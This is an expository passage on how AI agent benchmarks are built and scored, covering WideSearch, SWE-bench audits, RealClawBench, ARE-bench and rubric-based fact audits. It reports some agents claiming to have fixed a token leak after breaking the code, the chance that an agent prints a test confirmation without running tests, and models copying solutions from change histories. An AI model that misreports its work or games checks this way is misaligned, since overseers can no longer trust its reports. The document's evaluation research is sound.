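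The third person may decide a large part of the benchmark. If two people each answer 70% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on only 49%, and nearly all the rest will go to the third person. Careful annotators probably do better than 70%, but builders should publish how often the first two disagreed.

To expose mistakes that both people copied from the same source, annotators can record the page and passage behind each fact, the date they read it and any definition they relied on. They should also save a copy of each source. For the dated heat-pump question in the first section, they would save the list of approved products and every data sheet, since a manufacturer may later revise a noise figure.

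Long lists are harder to check. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a Korean benchmark of 228 tables, points out that certifying that a set is complete takes far more work than checking a single answer. For example, a reviewer could confirm all 533 rows of the Taylor Swift table without noticing that a concert is missing.

Comparing two independently made lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both are missing. Suppose one person finds 40 items and another finds 45, with 36 in common. The second person found 90% of the first person's items, so the second list probably contains about 90% of the full set. That puts the full set at about 50 items. The combined list has 49, so one item is probably missing. The estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same obscure items.

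### What the human score on LiveAgentBench leaves open

Even after these checks, people solved only 259 of LiveAgentBench's 374 tasks (69.25%). Li and colleagues don't explain why people failed the other 115. The tasks may have been hard or unclear, the web pages may have changed, or the scoring program may have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

The reason affects how to read the agents' scores. If most of the 115 tasks are faulty, even a perfect agent can't score much above 70%. If people got tired or missed a page, a good agent could score far higher.

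A designer could find out whether a task is hard or unclear by showing each person the gold answer and its source, then asking what went wrong. Someone who says "I missed that page" probably had a hard task, while someone who says "I thought you meant the financial year" probably had an unclear one. It would also help to have more people attempt the task. If six out of ten give the same "wrong" answer, the question may have a second reading or the gold answer may be wrong. Six different wrong answers would suggest that the task is hard.

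The best agent, Manus, solved 35.29% of the tasks. The paper's text gives 13.48% as the average for language models on their own, but the five scores in its table average about 10.4%. The 13.48 is the gap, in percentage points, between the table average and the agents' 23.85%.

These scores partly reflect which file types each product accepted. Li and colleagues counted a task as failed if a model couldn't accept its attachment. Gemini Deep Research scored lower overall than the plain Gemini 2.5 Pro model (14.17% versus 16.85%) because it didn't accept images, audio or video. On tasks with text files, it scored about twice as high. The systems tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer LiveAgentBench scores are hard to find, so the results are a poor guide to current agents.

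### Choosing a rule for each kind of answer

The right scoring rule depends on the form of the answer, and each rule makes its own mistakes:

| Answer | Rule | Right answer it may reject | Wrong answer it may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or code | Exact match, ignoring case and spacing | "Holland" for "the Netherlands" | A response that names several candidates, if the program only looks for the right one |
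| Number | Match within a set tolerance | The right figure in another unit | Last year's figure, if it has barely changed |
| Date or web address | Convert to a standard form, then compare | Another page with the same information | "3/4/2026" with the day and month swapped |
| Set | Compare the members in any order | A member under another name | An incomplete set, if a partial match counts as a pass |
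| Table | Match the rows, then compare cells | A whole row, if its name doesn't match | Lucky guesses in a yes-or-no column |
| Free wording | LLM judge | A valid but unusual phrasing | A fluent answer with one wrong detail |

LiveAgentBench's string matching is cheap and gives the same verdict every time, but it suits only short, fixed answers.

A benchmark with several kinds of answer should report a separate score for each. *SearchOS-V1* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating search agents, does this for the GISA benchmark. The system scored 76.5% on set answers and 50% on single answers, but these scores aren't comparable because only the set score includes partial credit. The paper's single-answer scores are also all multiples of one sixth, so they may be based on as few as six questions.

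### How WideSearch scores a table

For each WideSearch task, Wong and colleagues chose one or more key columns that identify a row, such as the date of a concert. They also chose a comparison rule for every column. The scoring then works like this:

1. A program checks that the response is a readable table with the required columns. If it isn't, the response scores zero. A language model can match column names that differ slightly in wording.
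2. The program removes stray spaces and standardises special characters. A language model then matches different names for the same thing in the key columns.
3. The program uses the keys to pair each row with its counterpart in the gold table. This also identifies missing and extra rows.
4. It compares the paired rows cell by cell, using each column's rule. In the concert table, the date, tour name and country need an exact match, while an LLM judge decides whether the city and venue mean the same as the gold answer.
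5. It calculates one score for whole rows and another for individual cells, and records whether the entire table is correct.

The row and cell scores use precision and recall, which the section on screening applied to classifiers. Here, precision is the share of what the agent returned that is correct, and recall is the share of the gold answer that the agent found. F1 combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

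F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. If the correct answer has ten rows and an agent returns just one of them, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%, which gives an F1 of 18%.

Suppose someone asks for every public swimming pool in a town, with its length and Sunday opening time. The key column is the pool's name, and this is the invented gold table next to an agent's response:

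| Pool | Gold answer | Agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey Baths | 25 m, 09:00 | 25 m, 9 am |
| Hartley Centre | 25 m, 08:00 | 25 m, **07:00** |
| Northgate Lido | 50 m, 10:00 | 50 m, 10:00 |
| Quayside Pool | 33 m, 08:30 | *missing* |

"9 am" counts as correct if the column's rule recognises different time formats. The agent returned three rows, two of them fully correct, and the gold table has four, so the table as a whole fails. Row precision is 2/3, row recall is 2/4 and row F1 is 57%. Including the names, the agent returned nine cells, eight of them correct, and the gold table has 12. Cell precision is 8/9, cell recall is 8/12 and cell F1 is 76%.

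If the agent had also listed a private gym, with three wrong cells, its cell F1 would fall to 67% and its row F1 to 50%. Padding the table with doubtful entries can therefore lower the score.

Partial credit can still seem too generous. *WideSearch search results on OpenRouter* (OpenRouter, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to list clinics near Fresno. The agent found three of the six clinics and got the Saturday hours wrong for one of them. Its cell F1 was 62.2%, since 14 of the 15 cells it returned were correct and the gold table had 30 cells, but anyone relying on the agent's table would have missed half the clinics.

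### Checking the scorer against people

Before accepting a WideSearch task, Wong and colleagues had a commercial agent respond to it. Their program and human experts both scored the response. If the two scores were less than 95% similar, the team revised the task or its gold answer and repeated the check.

They later had people mark 200 responses, one for each task, and compared these marks with the program's verdicts. Agreement was between 97.8% and 98.3% with each of four models as the LLM judge. This is good evidence that the choice among those models hardly matters, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, because the team had already revised the tasks until the program and the experts agreed. The people also marked responses against the gold tables, so a mistake in a gold table wouldn't have lowered agreement.

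High agreement on cells doesn't guarantee reliable verdicts on whole tables. A judge that wrongly rejects one correct cell in 1,000 would still fail about 39% of perfect tables with 500 judged cells. Builders who report whole-table success should have people check near misses, such as tables that failed because of one or two cells.

Later papers use other judges. *Web$hell* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Luna and *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, neither of which was in the original comparison. A gap of a point or two between papers may therefore come entirely from the difference in judges.

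### How people and agents do on WideSearch

Wong and colleagues ran two studies with people. In one, 30 participants spent an average of 2.33 hours per task, as mentioned in the section on rewriting, and consulted an average of 44 web pages. Two people did each task, and the averages include only the more accurate of the two.

The other study tested how often one person working alone gets everything right. Ten people each took two tasks, with no time limit and any tools they liked, including AI assistants. They completed four of the 20 tasks (20%) perfectly. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%. Several people checking one another's work do far better, but the team made the gold tables in a similar way, so this doesn't independently show that the tables are correct.

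In August 2025, the best system, a group of agents running OpenAI's o3 model, got 5.1% of tables completely right. The abstract of the later conference version by Wong and colleagues puts the best result at 7%. Scores have since risen, and *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 38.5%. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for six recent models. Its results table doesn't specify the measure, but the scores are at the level of cell F1, not whole-table success.

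| Date | System | Source | Cell F1 | Whole tables correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | One person alone | Wong and colleagues | 82.4% | 20% |
| August 2025 | Several o3 agents | Wong and colleagues | 57.3% | 5.1% |
| April 2026 | Web2BigTable | Huang and colleagues | 80.1% | 38.5% |
| July 2026 | SearchOS | *SearchOS-V1* | 80.3% | – |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenRouter | 84.0% | 21.0% |
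| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | OpenRouter | 68.2% | 20.2% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* | 84.0% (probably) | – |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* | 86.3% (probably) | – |

The best agents now do about as well as one person working alone, although the human sample is tiny and OpenRouter used only about half the tasks for these two results. The gap between the two scores for Claude Opus 5 probably comes mostly from the test set-up, because OpenRouter let models read only excerpts from search results, not full pages.

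The choice of measure also affects the results. In OpenRouter's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points ahead of Claude Opus 5 on cells but less than one point ahead on whole tables. A single wrong cell fails a table, so whole-table scoring gives little information about agents that often come close. *Ko-WideSearch* found a similar pattern. GPT-5.5 identified set members with an F1 of 92.8%, but its row F1 was 53.7% and it got only 19.3% of tables completely right.

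The 38.5% for Web2BigTable needs some caution. Huang and colleagues let the system learn from 20 practice questions, made by changing details in the benchmark's own questions, such as the number of items or the time range. Without the planning skills it learned from them, the system got 7% of tables right. Learning to divide up a large search is a real improvement, but the gain would probably be smaller on requests less similar to the practice questions. *SearchOS-V1* also reports a cell F1 of 73.8% for Web2BigTable, lower than the 80.1% that Huang and colleagues report.

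### What audits find after release

Careful checking before release can miss many faults, and SWE-bench is the best-documented case. Each of its tasks comes with the tests that developers wrote when they fixed the reported problem. Some tests check that the problem is gone, while others check that the rest of the software still works. The agent sees the report and the code but not the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 professional developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any of them was enough to reject it, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for tests that might fail a valid solution, and many tasks had both problems. One test passed only if a warning used the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in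 a discussion the agent couldn't see.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that passed review. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on this version. The retained tasks were easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so removing faulty tasks probably explains part of the increase.

Many faults remained. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that the o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

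- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the report didn't mention. One expected a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix with another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, although the other 362 may have faults too. If all 82 were impossible, an agent without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

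OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the report didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the report for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. This proves that the models had seen those tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

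OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this process confirmed faults in 200. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found faults in 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The audit's figure may be lower partly because OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Those tests inflate agents' scores, while overly strict tests lower them.

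OpenAI attributes many of these faults to where the tasks came from. People write issue reports for colleagues who can ask questions, and they write tests to check one particular fix. The company wants experienced developers to build new benchmarks. A less drastic remedy would be to keep the real reports but have developers write new tests that accept any valid solution. This would preserve the evidence of what people wanted fixed, though models could still have memorized the original fixes.

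### Expiry, leakage and renewal

Even a correct gold answer can become outdated. If 1% of a benchmark's answers become outdated each month, about 11% will be wrong after a year, and the agents that find the newest information will lose the most points. Evidence can also disappear while the answer is still correct. Li and colleagues found agents that had planned a task correctly but failed because a website had shut down. Software changes cause similar problems. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that it has validated on its own systems.

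Builders can recheck a sample of answers every few months and remove or update the expired ones. They can also give agents a fixed collection of saved documents, as *BrowseComp-Plus* does. This gives every agent the same evidence, but the benchmark no longer tests how well agents use the live web.

Leakage of answers into training data is harder to reverse. If a question comes from a public forum, models may already have been trained on the replies. Questions from private logs are safer until someone publishes the benchmark. OpenAI suggests putting published test sets behind a password and including canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that help developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Both measures depend on other people's cooperation. Builders get more protection by keeping the test answers private and scoring responses on their own server.

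Answers can also leak during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Builders should remove these histories from the files and block web pages that contain the benchmark's answers.

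Replacing old questions with new ones is the most thorough remedy for both expiry and leakage. Li and colleagues designed their process to be repeated with new public posts. Each round requires additional work from annotators, and the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. If this year's agent scores 48% on the new set and last year's scored 60% on the old one, the drop may be entirely due to harder questions.

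Builders can run the same agents on the old and new questions in the same month. An agent that scores lower on the new questions may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Having people attempt both sets helps to show which explanation is right. In *LiveBrowseComp*, human testers solved almost the same share of the old and new questions, which suggests that the new ones were not much harder.

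## Turning recorded agent sessions into runnable tasks

A question about which heat pumps qualify for a grant makes sense to any agent with a search tool. Requests that people type in the middle of a working session often don't. Suppose a developer has spent an hour with an agent on a program that sends out invoices, then types this invented request:

> ok do the same for the refund emails, but leave the old template alone this time

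To act on this request, an agent needs the program's files, including the changes from the past hour. It also has to know what "the same" refers to and what went wrong with the old template, and it may need software that the first agent installed during the session. The builder has to supply these things, because without them even a perfect agent could only guess.

Builders can either turn the request into a clean, self-contained task, as in RealClawBench, or restore the untidy project as it was when the user made the request, as in ARE-bench.

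### Making a clean task

Lv and colleagues transformed each session they selected for RealClawBench in three ways. They first rebuilt the workspace, using the logs to recover the files, the other software the project needed and where results should go. If a task relied on a private service, they made a stand-in for the service or dropped the task.

They then rewrote the request so that it stood alone. In the invoice example, "the same" would have to be replaced with a description of the change. The rewrite couldn't change the type of task, hint at the solution or mention evidence that the agent wouldn't have.

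Finally, the team wrote a verifier that inspects the finished workspace, the text the agent printed and the results of short commands. Trial runs with agents exposed faults such as instructions that gave away the answer and tasks that an agent could pass without using the workspace. They repaired a fault only if the original session supported the change, and otherwise rejected the task.

One finished task is to write a script for the animation software Manim that produces a video about the chain rule in calculus. The instruction specifies the file's location, the names of seven scenes, the picture size and a white background. The verifier can check these features but not whether the video explains the chain rule. It accepts a script with only six of the seven scenes, but requires a standard block of code at the end of the file that the published instruction doesn't mention. Manim doesn't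 need this block, so a script that makes a good video could fail.

### The leaking error message

In another task, a program logs in to Lark, a workplace messaging platform. When a login fails, the program copies Lark's raw reply into its error message. The reply may contain access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, so anyone who can read the error might be able to get into the account. The project already has a function that removes such secrets, and the agent has to make the program use it on the reply without breaking the rest of the login code.

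The verifier checks that the main functions still exist, the expression that inserted the raw reply is gone, and a failed login still raises an error. It also requires a test run and a confirmation line in the agent's printed output.

Of 44 runs, 18 passed and 26 failed. In one successful run, GPT-5.5's first edit failed because the text it tried to replace didn't match the file. The model reread the file, corrected the edit, ran the tests and printed the confirmation. In some of the worst runs, the agent had read only part of the file and deleted essential login functions while trying to repair it. It often ended these runs with a plausible summary in which it claimed to have fixed the leak.

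Other runs failed because the agent left out the confirmation line, although its edit was mostly correct. The developer presumably wanted to keep tokens out of error messages, and the line doesn't help with that. It could matter if another program was waiting for it, and ignoring an explicit instruction is a fault in itself. But Lv and colleagues don't say whether the developer asked for the line or the builders added it. The line is also weak evidence that the agent ran the tests, because an agent can print it without running them. Scoring the repair and the line separately would show which agents can fix the leak and which follow instructions about output. The paper doesn't report how many runs failed only because of the line, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

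Wu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *SWE-Together* (2026) that fixed checks can enforce incidental details or demand behaviour that nobody requested. Fixed checks can also be too lenient. The leak check looks for one particular expression, so an agent could pass it without fixing the leak by copying the raw reply into a variable and inserting the variable instead. The other tests might catch this, but a more direct test would make a login fail with a fake token in the reply and check whether the token appears in the error message.

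### Results, and what a judge needs to see

Lv and colleagues tested 14 models, with a limit of ten minutes per task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed an average of 65.8% of the tasks over three runs, and the worst, GPT-OSS 120B, passed 42.7%. Opus 4.7 passed 75.1% of the tasks at least once, so it passed some tasks in some runs but not others. A 15-minute limit would have raised the average pass rate across models only from 55.8% to 56.2%. All the models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

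These scores come from the verifiers, but the team also tested whether an LLM judge could score the responses. People sorted one response to each of the 281 tasks into five categories, such as done, partly done and failed. One version of the judge, or "auditor", received the task, the rubric and the agent's final output. The other also received evidence from the run, including a summary of the agent's tool use and the results of the verifier's checks.

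| | Final output only | With execution evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as people | 31.7% | 81.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.128 | 0.748 |
| Unfinished work marked as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Finished work not marked as done | 64.9% | 12.3% |

The auditor without execution evidence rejected finished work more often than it accepted false claims, which makes sense because a brief final message may not show that the files are correct. The second auditor, which had that evidence, could also see the verifier's checks, so part of its improvement may come from copying them. A better test of how much execution evidence helps would give an auditor the files and tool records but not the checks. The paper also doesn't report how often the verifiers agreed with people, which matters more for the leaderboard.

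### Keeping the project as it was

For ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues recruited researchers who supplied agent sessions and full workspaces from their own projects. The builders chose a request and replayed the recorded file changes up to that point, without cleaning anything up. The resulting workspaces contain 41 files on average, and in 65% of the 75 tasks, an agent wrote some of these files earlier in the session. If the replay didn't match the transcript, or the builders couldn't recover something the task needed, they discarded that starting point.

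The instruction keeps the current request and adds output locations, a description of the available tools and the summary of earlier requests. The summary leaves out anything the original agent had planned but not yet done, because those plans could reveal a solution.

In one task, a researcher is trying to reproduce a paper on matching photographs to a three-dimensional scene. Training has started, but one of the error measures that guide it is stuck at zero and each step takes about 28 seconds. Two agents got the training going again. One passed all 20 checks, while the other passed only 16 because its version no longer followed the paper's method. For example, it replaced a distance with its square but didn't adjust the thresholds that depended on it. A test that checked only whether training ran would have given both agents the same score. Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether the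 changes made the trained model less accurate, but the researcher had asked for a reproduction of the paper, so departing from its method still matters.

Even this restoration is approximate. The builders downloaded the dataset again from public sources, and they installed compatible versions of some software because the session hadn't recorded the original ones.

### Learning from what the user said next

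ARE-bench has 1,173 yes-or-no checks, about 16 per task. Many test requirements that aren't stated in the instruction. In the training task, only two of the 20 checks come directly from stated requirements. The agent has to infer the requirements behind the other 18 from the paper, the earlier conversation or normal research practice.

The user's later messages can reveal such unstated requirements. Suppose a researcher asks for a chart comparing two methods and then responds to the agent's attempt. These invented messages would have different effects on the checklist:

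| Later message | What the builder does |
|---|---|
| "There are no error bars, so I can't tell if the difference is real" | Adds a check, since a competent researcher would have included them |
| "Use the green from our slides" | Leaves it out as a personal preference |
| "Add last year's results too" | Leaves it out as a new request |

To guard against hindsight, Lin and colleagues keep a check only if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the time of the original request. They also make sure the instruction and workspace contain nothing from later in the session. When an agent fails a check during testing, the task's author reviews whether the check was fair, and a task that passes this review goes to another reviewer. If an agent passes every check, the builders can't add requirements it couldn't have inferred just to lower its score.

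The people who decide what an agent could have inferred already know what the user said next, which is a weakness because a requirement often seems obvious once someone has stated it. A stricter method would be to give the instruction and workspace to a researcher who hasn't seen the rest of the session and ask them what a good result would need. But any mistakes here probably have little effect on the scores, because the checks discovered through later feedback lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point for the three models with published figures.

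### What the history and workspace add

GPT-6.1-Sol did best, passing every check on 66.2% of tasks on average over three runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.9%, and the other five models each scored below 40%. GPT-6.1-Sol passed 92.7% of the checks in an average task, and in 47 of its 76 failed runs it missed only one or two.

Lin and colleagues then rescored the same work using different parts of the checklist. The first score in this table covers only the explicit delivery requirements and general professional standards. The second also covers requirements from the session's history and workspace.

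| Model | Delivery and general standards | With history and workspace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Some of this fall is inevitable, because adding checks can only lower an all-or-nothing score. Removing the same number of checks at random would show how much of the fall comes from the history and workspace. Still, of the runs that passed the first group of checks, 42% of DeepSeek's, 54% of GLM's and 59% of Kimi's failed at least one requirement from the history or workspace, so counting them all as successes would be misleading. The history and workspace checks also separate models that looked equally good on the basic checks.

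The scores also depend on an LLM judge. When two other judges scored 9,874 of the same checks, they agreed on 92.8% and mostly disagreed because one was stricter. With 16 checks per task, that averages about one disagreement per task, which can easily turn a pass into a fail. The judges ranked the models similarly, but the paper has no independent human verdicts to show which judge is right.

### Merging requests and reversing changes

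Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) take an approach between these two in *DuMateBench*. Their 200 tasks come from sessions on DuMate, Baidu's agent platform. The researchers restore the files, including the clutter, to their state just before the chosen request. If the user clarified the request over several messages, they merge those messages into one instruction. The tested agent therefore gets some details at the start that the original agent received only after a first attempt.

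The environment is also deliberately less reliable. Software that a task needs may be missing, and a program interrupts the network at random. These faults make runs more like real work when things go wrong, but the paper gives no evidence that they are as common in real use as in the benchmark.

In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, the team added misleading files, such as old versions with conflicting figures. At the highest level of clutter, four agent systems lost 9 to 20 percentage points, while DuMate lost less than two. DuMate also ranked first with all four models in the main test. However, the tasks came from DuMate's own users and Baidu employees helped build the benchmark, so using another company's sessions would make the comparison fairer.

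In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) test agents on requests from developers at Meta. They couldn't reliably restore old versions of the company's codebase, because some of its tools expire within months and its code search covers mainly the latest version. Instead, they take the current codebase and reverse the change that the developer accepted after the original request. The agent gets the developer's exact words and has to make the change again. They score the result with tests that fail without the change and pass with it.

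This produced Harvest, a benchmark of 132 tasks on which five models scored between 42.9% and 58.2%. Keeping developers' exact words preserves internal names and shorthand that only make sense inside Meta's codebase. But the case study includes only conversations with a single user message, and it doesn't restore unfinished changes from the developer's machine. As the codebase changes, old edits become impossible to reverse cleanly, so the team has to keep replacing tasks. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't prove that an agent met the developer's broader intent.

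All these methods give the agent one instruction. Replaying the whole conversation is harder, because the user's recorded replies may not fit what a new agent does. A complaint that the agent changed code too early, for instance, makes no sense if the new agent hasn't done so. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the user in its 109 coding tasks, and the model sends follow-up messages only when they suit the situation.

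In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) found that this kind of simulated user often became passive when an agent took a new path. Their alternative tracks what the user wanted and what would satisfy them, instead of relying on a script of messages. It adapted better, but in about half of the replays it asked for extra work that the real user hadn't requested.

### Clean or untidy

The methods differ in what they preserve:

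| | RealClawBench | ARE-bench | DuMateBench | REAP's Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Rewritten to stand alone | Kept, with a summary of earlier ones | Merged from one or more messages | Exact words |
| Starting files | Rebuilt and cleaned | Replayed with clutter | Restored with clutter | Current code without the accepted change |
| Scoring | Program | LLM judge with yes-or-no checks | Program and LLM judge | Software tests |

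An untidy workspace is more realistic because finding the right file and respecting earlier decisions are part of the job. But ARE-bench's instructions are still more explicit than what most people would type. Its tasks also tend to come from near the middle of a session, where requests were slightly harder in a small trial, so they don't represent all the requests in the sessions. None of these projects tested the same requests in both a cleaned and an original workspace, so nobody knows how much cleaning alone changes the scores.

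Clean tasks are safer to publish. Lv and colleagues inspected all 281 finished packages and found no remaining personal details or passwords. In an untidy workspace, someone also has to check old drafts and abandoned files unrelated to the task. Lin and colleagues replace names and other identifying details and release only the files needed to reproduce each task. This protects the researchers but may remove some of the clutter the benchmark is meant to preserve. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the 852 tasks in *EnterpriseClawBench* from one company's workplace sessions and released none of them because the files contained internal material. Meta's tasks are private for the same reason.

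ARE-bench's untidy tasks also cost more to run. One pass through RealClawBench's 281 tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $47, or 17 cents per task. Running GPT-6.1-Sol on ARE-bench cost about $2.17 per task, or $163 for all 75. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough, and the ARE-bench figure leaves out the cost of the specialised processors that eight tasks need. Neither paper reports how many hours people spent building the tasks.

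Clean tasks are easier to reproduce as well. A program that applies fixed rules to the same files should give the same result each time, but an LLM judge may not. ARE-bench also gives agents internet access when the original session had it, so the information they find can change between runs.

For a public leaderboard, the clean version is usually more practical. A company testing agents on its own work has less reason to clean up every task, because it can keep the tasks private. It could turn a few dozen requests into both clean and uncleaned tasks and check whether the same agent scores highest on each set.

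## Scoring requests that have no single right answer

A program can't check advice about replacing a boiler the way it can check whether a repaired login function still leaks tokens. Most of the benchmarks described so far either drop requests for advice or convert them into questions with fixed answers. The main alternative is to keep the requests and score the responses with a rubric.

### Dividing a judgement into checks

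Nobody could write a gold answer to the boiler question from the first section, but heating engineers could probably agree on some things a good reply would do, such as allowing for the boiler's age, comparing the cost of a repair with that of a heat pump, and getting the current grant right. Each of these can become a rubric item, which a judge marks as met or not met. Negative items take points away if, for example, the reply tells the owner to take the gas burner apart.

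These items can check the facts, the coverage and some of the reasoning, but they can't determine whether this person should buy the heat pump. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that experts judge quality as a whole, and that breaking this judgement into separate checks "inevitably loses information".

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* requires each item to cover one relevant point, without overlapping the others, in terms that a judge can verify. An item about whether a legal report cites a particular article of the civil code meets these requirements, but one about whether the discussion is "sufficient and comprehensive" doesn't. When training its own model, StepFun also dropped the middle mark, "partially satisfied", because judges agreed on it less often. Some items are still hard to judge consistently. In *Autorubric* (2026), verdicts conflicted on 27.9% of the criteria that called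 for critical analysis, compared with 21.5% overall.

Experts wrote the rubrics for *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, and weighted each criterion from −10 to 10. A second expert agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Language models can write rubrics more cheaply, but *RubricBench* (2026) rated 17.9% of model-written criteria as largely unnecessary, compared with 10.1% of human-written ones. When an instruction was impossible, the human rubric required the response to admit this, while the model's rubric checked for particular software libraries. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average on deliberately hard comparisons. The gain on ordinary responses is probably smaller.

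### Adding a fact check

For each of the 230 questions in *AgenticFinBench*, a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, drafts a rubric from the question alone and reviews it in a separate call. Neither call includes any responses, so the model can't tailor the rubric items to a particular one.

The positive items are worth 100 points in total: 20 for completing the task, 35 for explanation and reasoning, 30 for evidence and accuracy, and 15 for explaining the answer's scope and limits. The items in each group share its points equally. A major error subtracts 12 points. A critical error subtracts 25 and caps the final score at 60, and a fundamental error subtracts 80 and caps it at 20.

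One user, using Nvidia as an example, asked how a company's price-earnings ratio (its share price divided by its earnings per share) relates to its share price, and whether the price could still rise if the ratio didn't. The rubric has 23 positive and eight negative items. Defining the ratio correctly adds 5 points, and inverting it subtracts 25. Insisting that the price can't rise unless the ratio does subtracts 80, because it ignores growth in earnings.

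A judge working from such a list may not notice that a convincing figure is false, so the benchmark adds an audit:

1. A model splits the response into separate factual claims, leaving out forecasts and opinions.
2. An auditor, which is also a language model, checks whether the agent's record supports each claim. Search results and calculations count as support, but the agent's own reasoning doesn't.
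3. The auditor checks whether the claim is true, looking for outside evidence if the record isn't enough. It treats a claim as refuted only if evidence contradicts it.

These are the possible outcomes, with examples from the benchmark:

| Does the record support it? | Is it true? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Refuted | Hallucinated | A share price "up 16.6%" this year, when the retrieved data implied a fall of about 17% |
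| No | Verified | Verified but ungrounded | A correct definition of the cost of capital that the agent hadn't looked up |
| No | Unclear | Unverified | An exact range for property yields |
| Yes | Any verdict | Grounded | Average inflation of 3%, copied from reading notes that misreport a book |

Checking claims only against the agent's record would produce many false alarms, because 43% to 91% of the claims without support in the record were true, depending on the system.

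A confirmed factual error costs 3, 12 or 25 points, depending on how much it damages the answer. This applies even if the agent copied the error from a source. Several claims that share one underlying error incur a single penalty, less any positive points the error has already cost. The final score is

$$Q=\min\{M,\ \max[0,\ W-D_{\text{rub}}-D_{\text{hall}}]\},$$

where $W$ is the number of positive points left after the audit, $D_{\text{rub}}$ the penalties from the original rubric, $D_{\text{hall}}$ the extra penalties from the audit, and $M$ the lowest limit that applies, or 100 if there is none.

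For example, a user asked what the investment fund BITQ invests in. One agent's response earned 92.5 positive points and triggered no negative items. But it attributed the fund's fee to active stock picking, when the prospectus describes a fund that tracks an index. The audit counted this as a major error and deducted 12 points, so the score was min{100, max[0, 92.5 − 0 − 12]} = 80.5.

### What the audit changed

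NashNova Research tested 18 combinations of model and harness. Before the audit, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the Pi harness, came first. The audit lowered its score by 7.58 points, to 87.84, and it fell to fourth. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex CLI, lost only 0.27 points and rose from fifth to first with 89.20. The top four are within 1.4 points of one another and their margins of error overlap, so their exact order is uncertain, but the audit clearly removed DeepSeek's lead.

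DeepSeek's responses in Pi contained an average of 127 factual claims, compared with 46 for the new leader. Only 0.62% of DeepSeek's claims were hallucinated, but 41.7% of its responses contained at least one hallucination. The new leader made fewer claims and got a smaller share of them wrong, so only 3% of its responses had a hallucination.

Average quality across the 18 combinations fell from 89.44 on questions that needed only direct retrieval to 79.18 on the most complex ones. The easiest group had only ten questions. Each question also has its own rubric, so stricter rubrics for the complex questions may explain part of the fall.

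Experts checked samples of the automatic judgements without knowing which model had written each response. Two experts labelled each case and a third settled disagreements:

| Judgement | Evaluator agrees with settled label | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record support the claim? | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Is the unsupported claim true? | 91.6% | 90.3% |
| Is the positive item met? | 87.1% | 86.4% |
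| Is the negative item triggered? | 84.8% | 85.4% |

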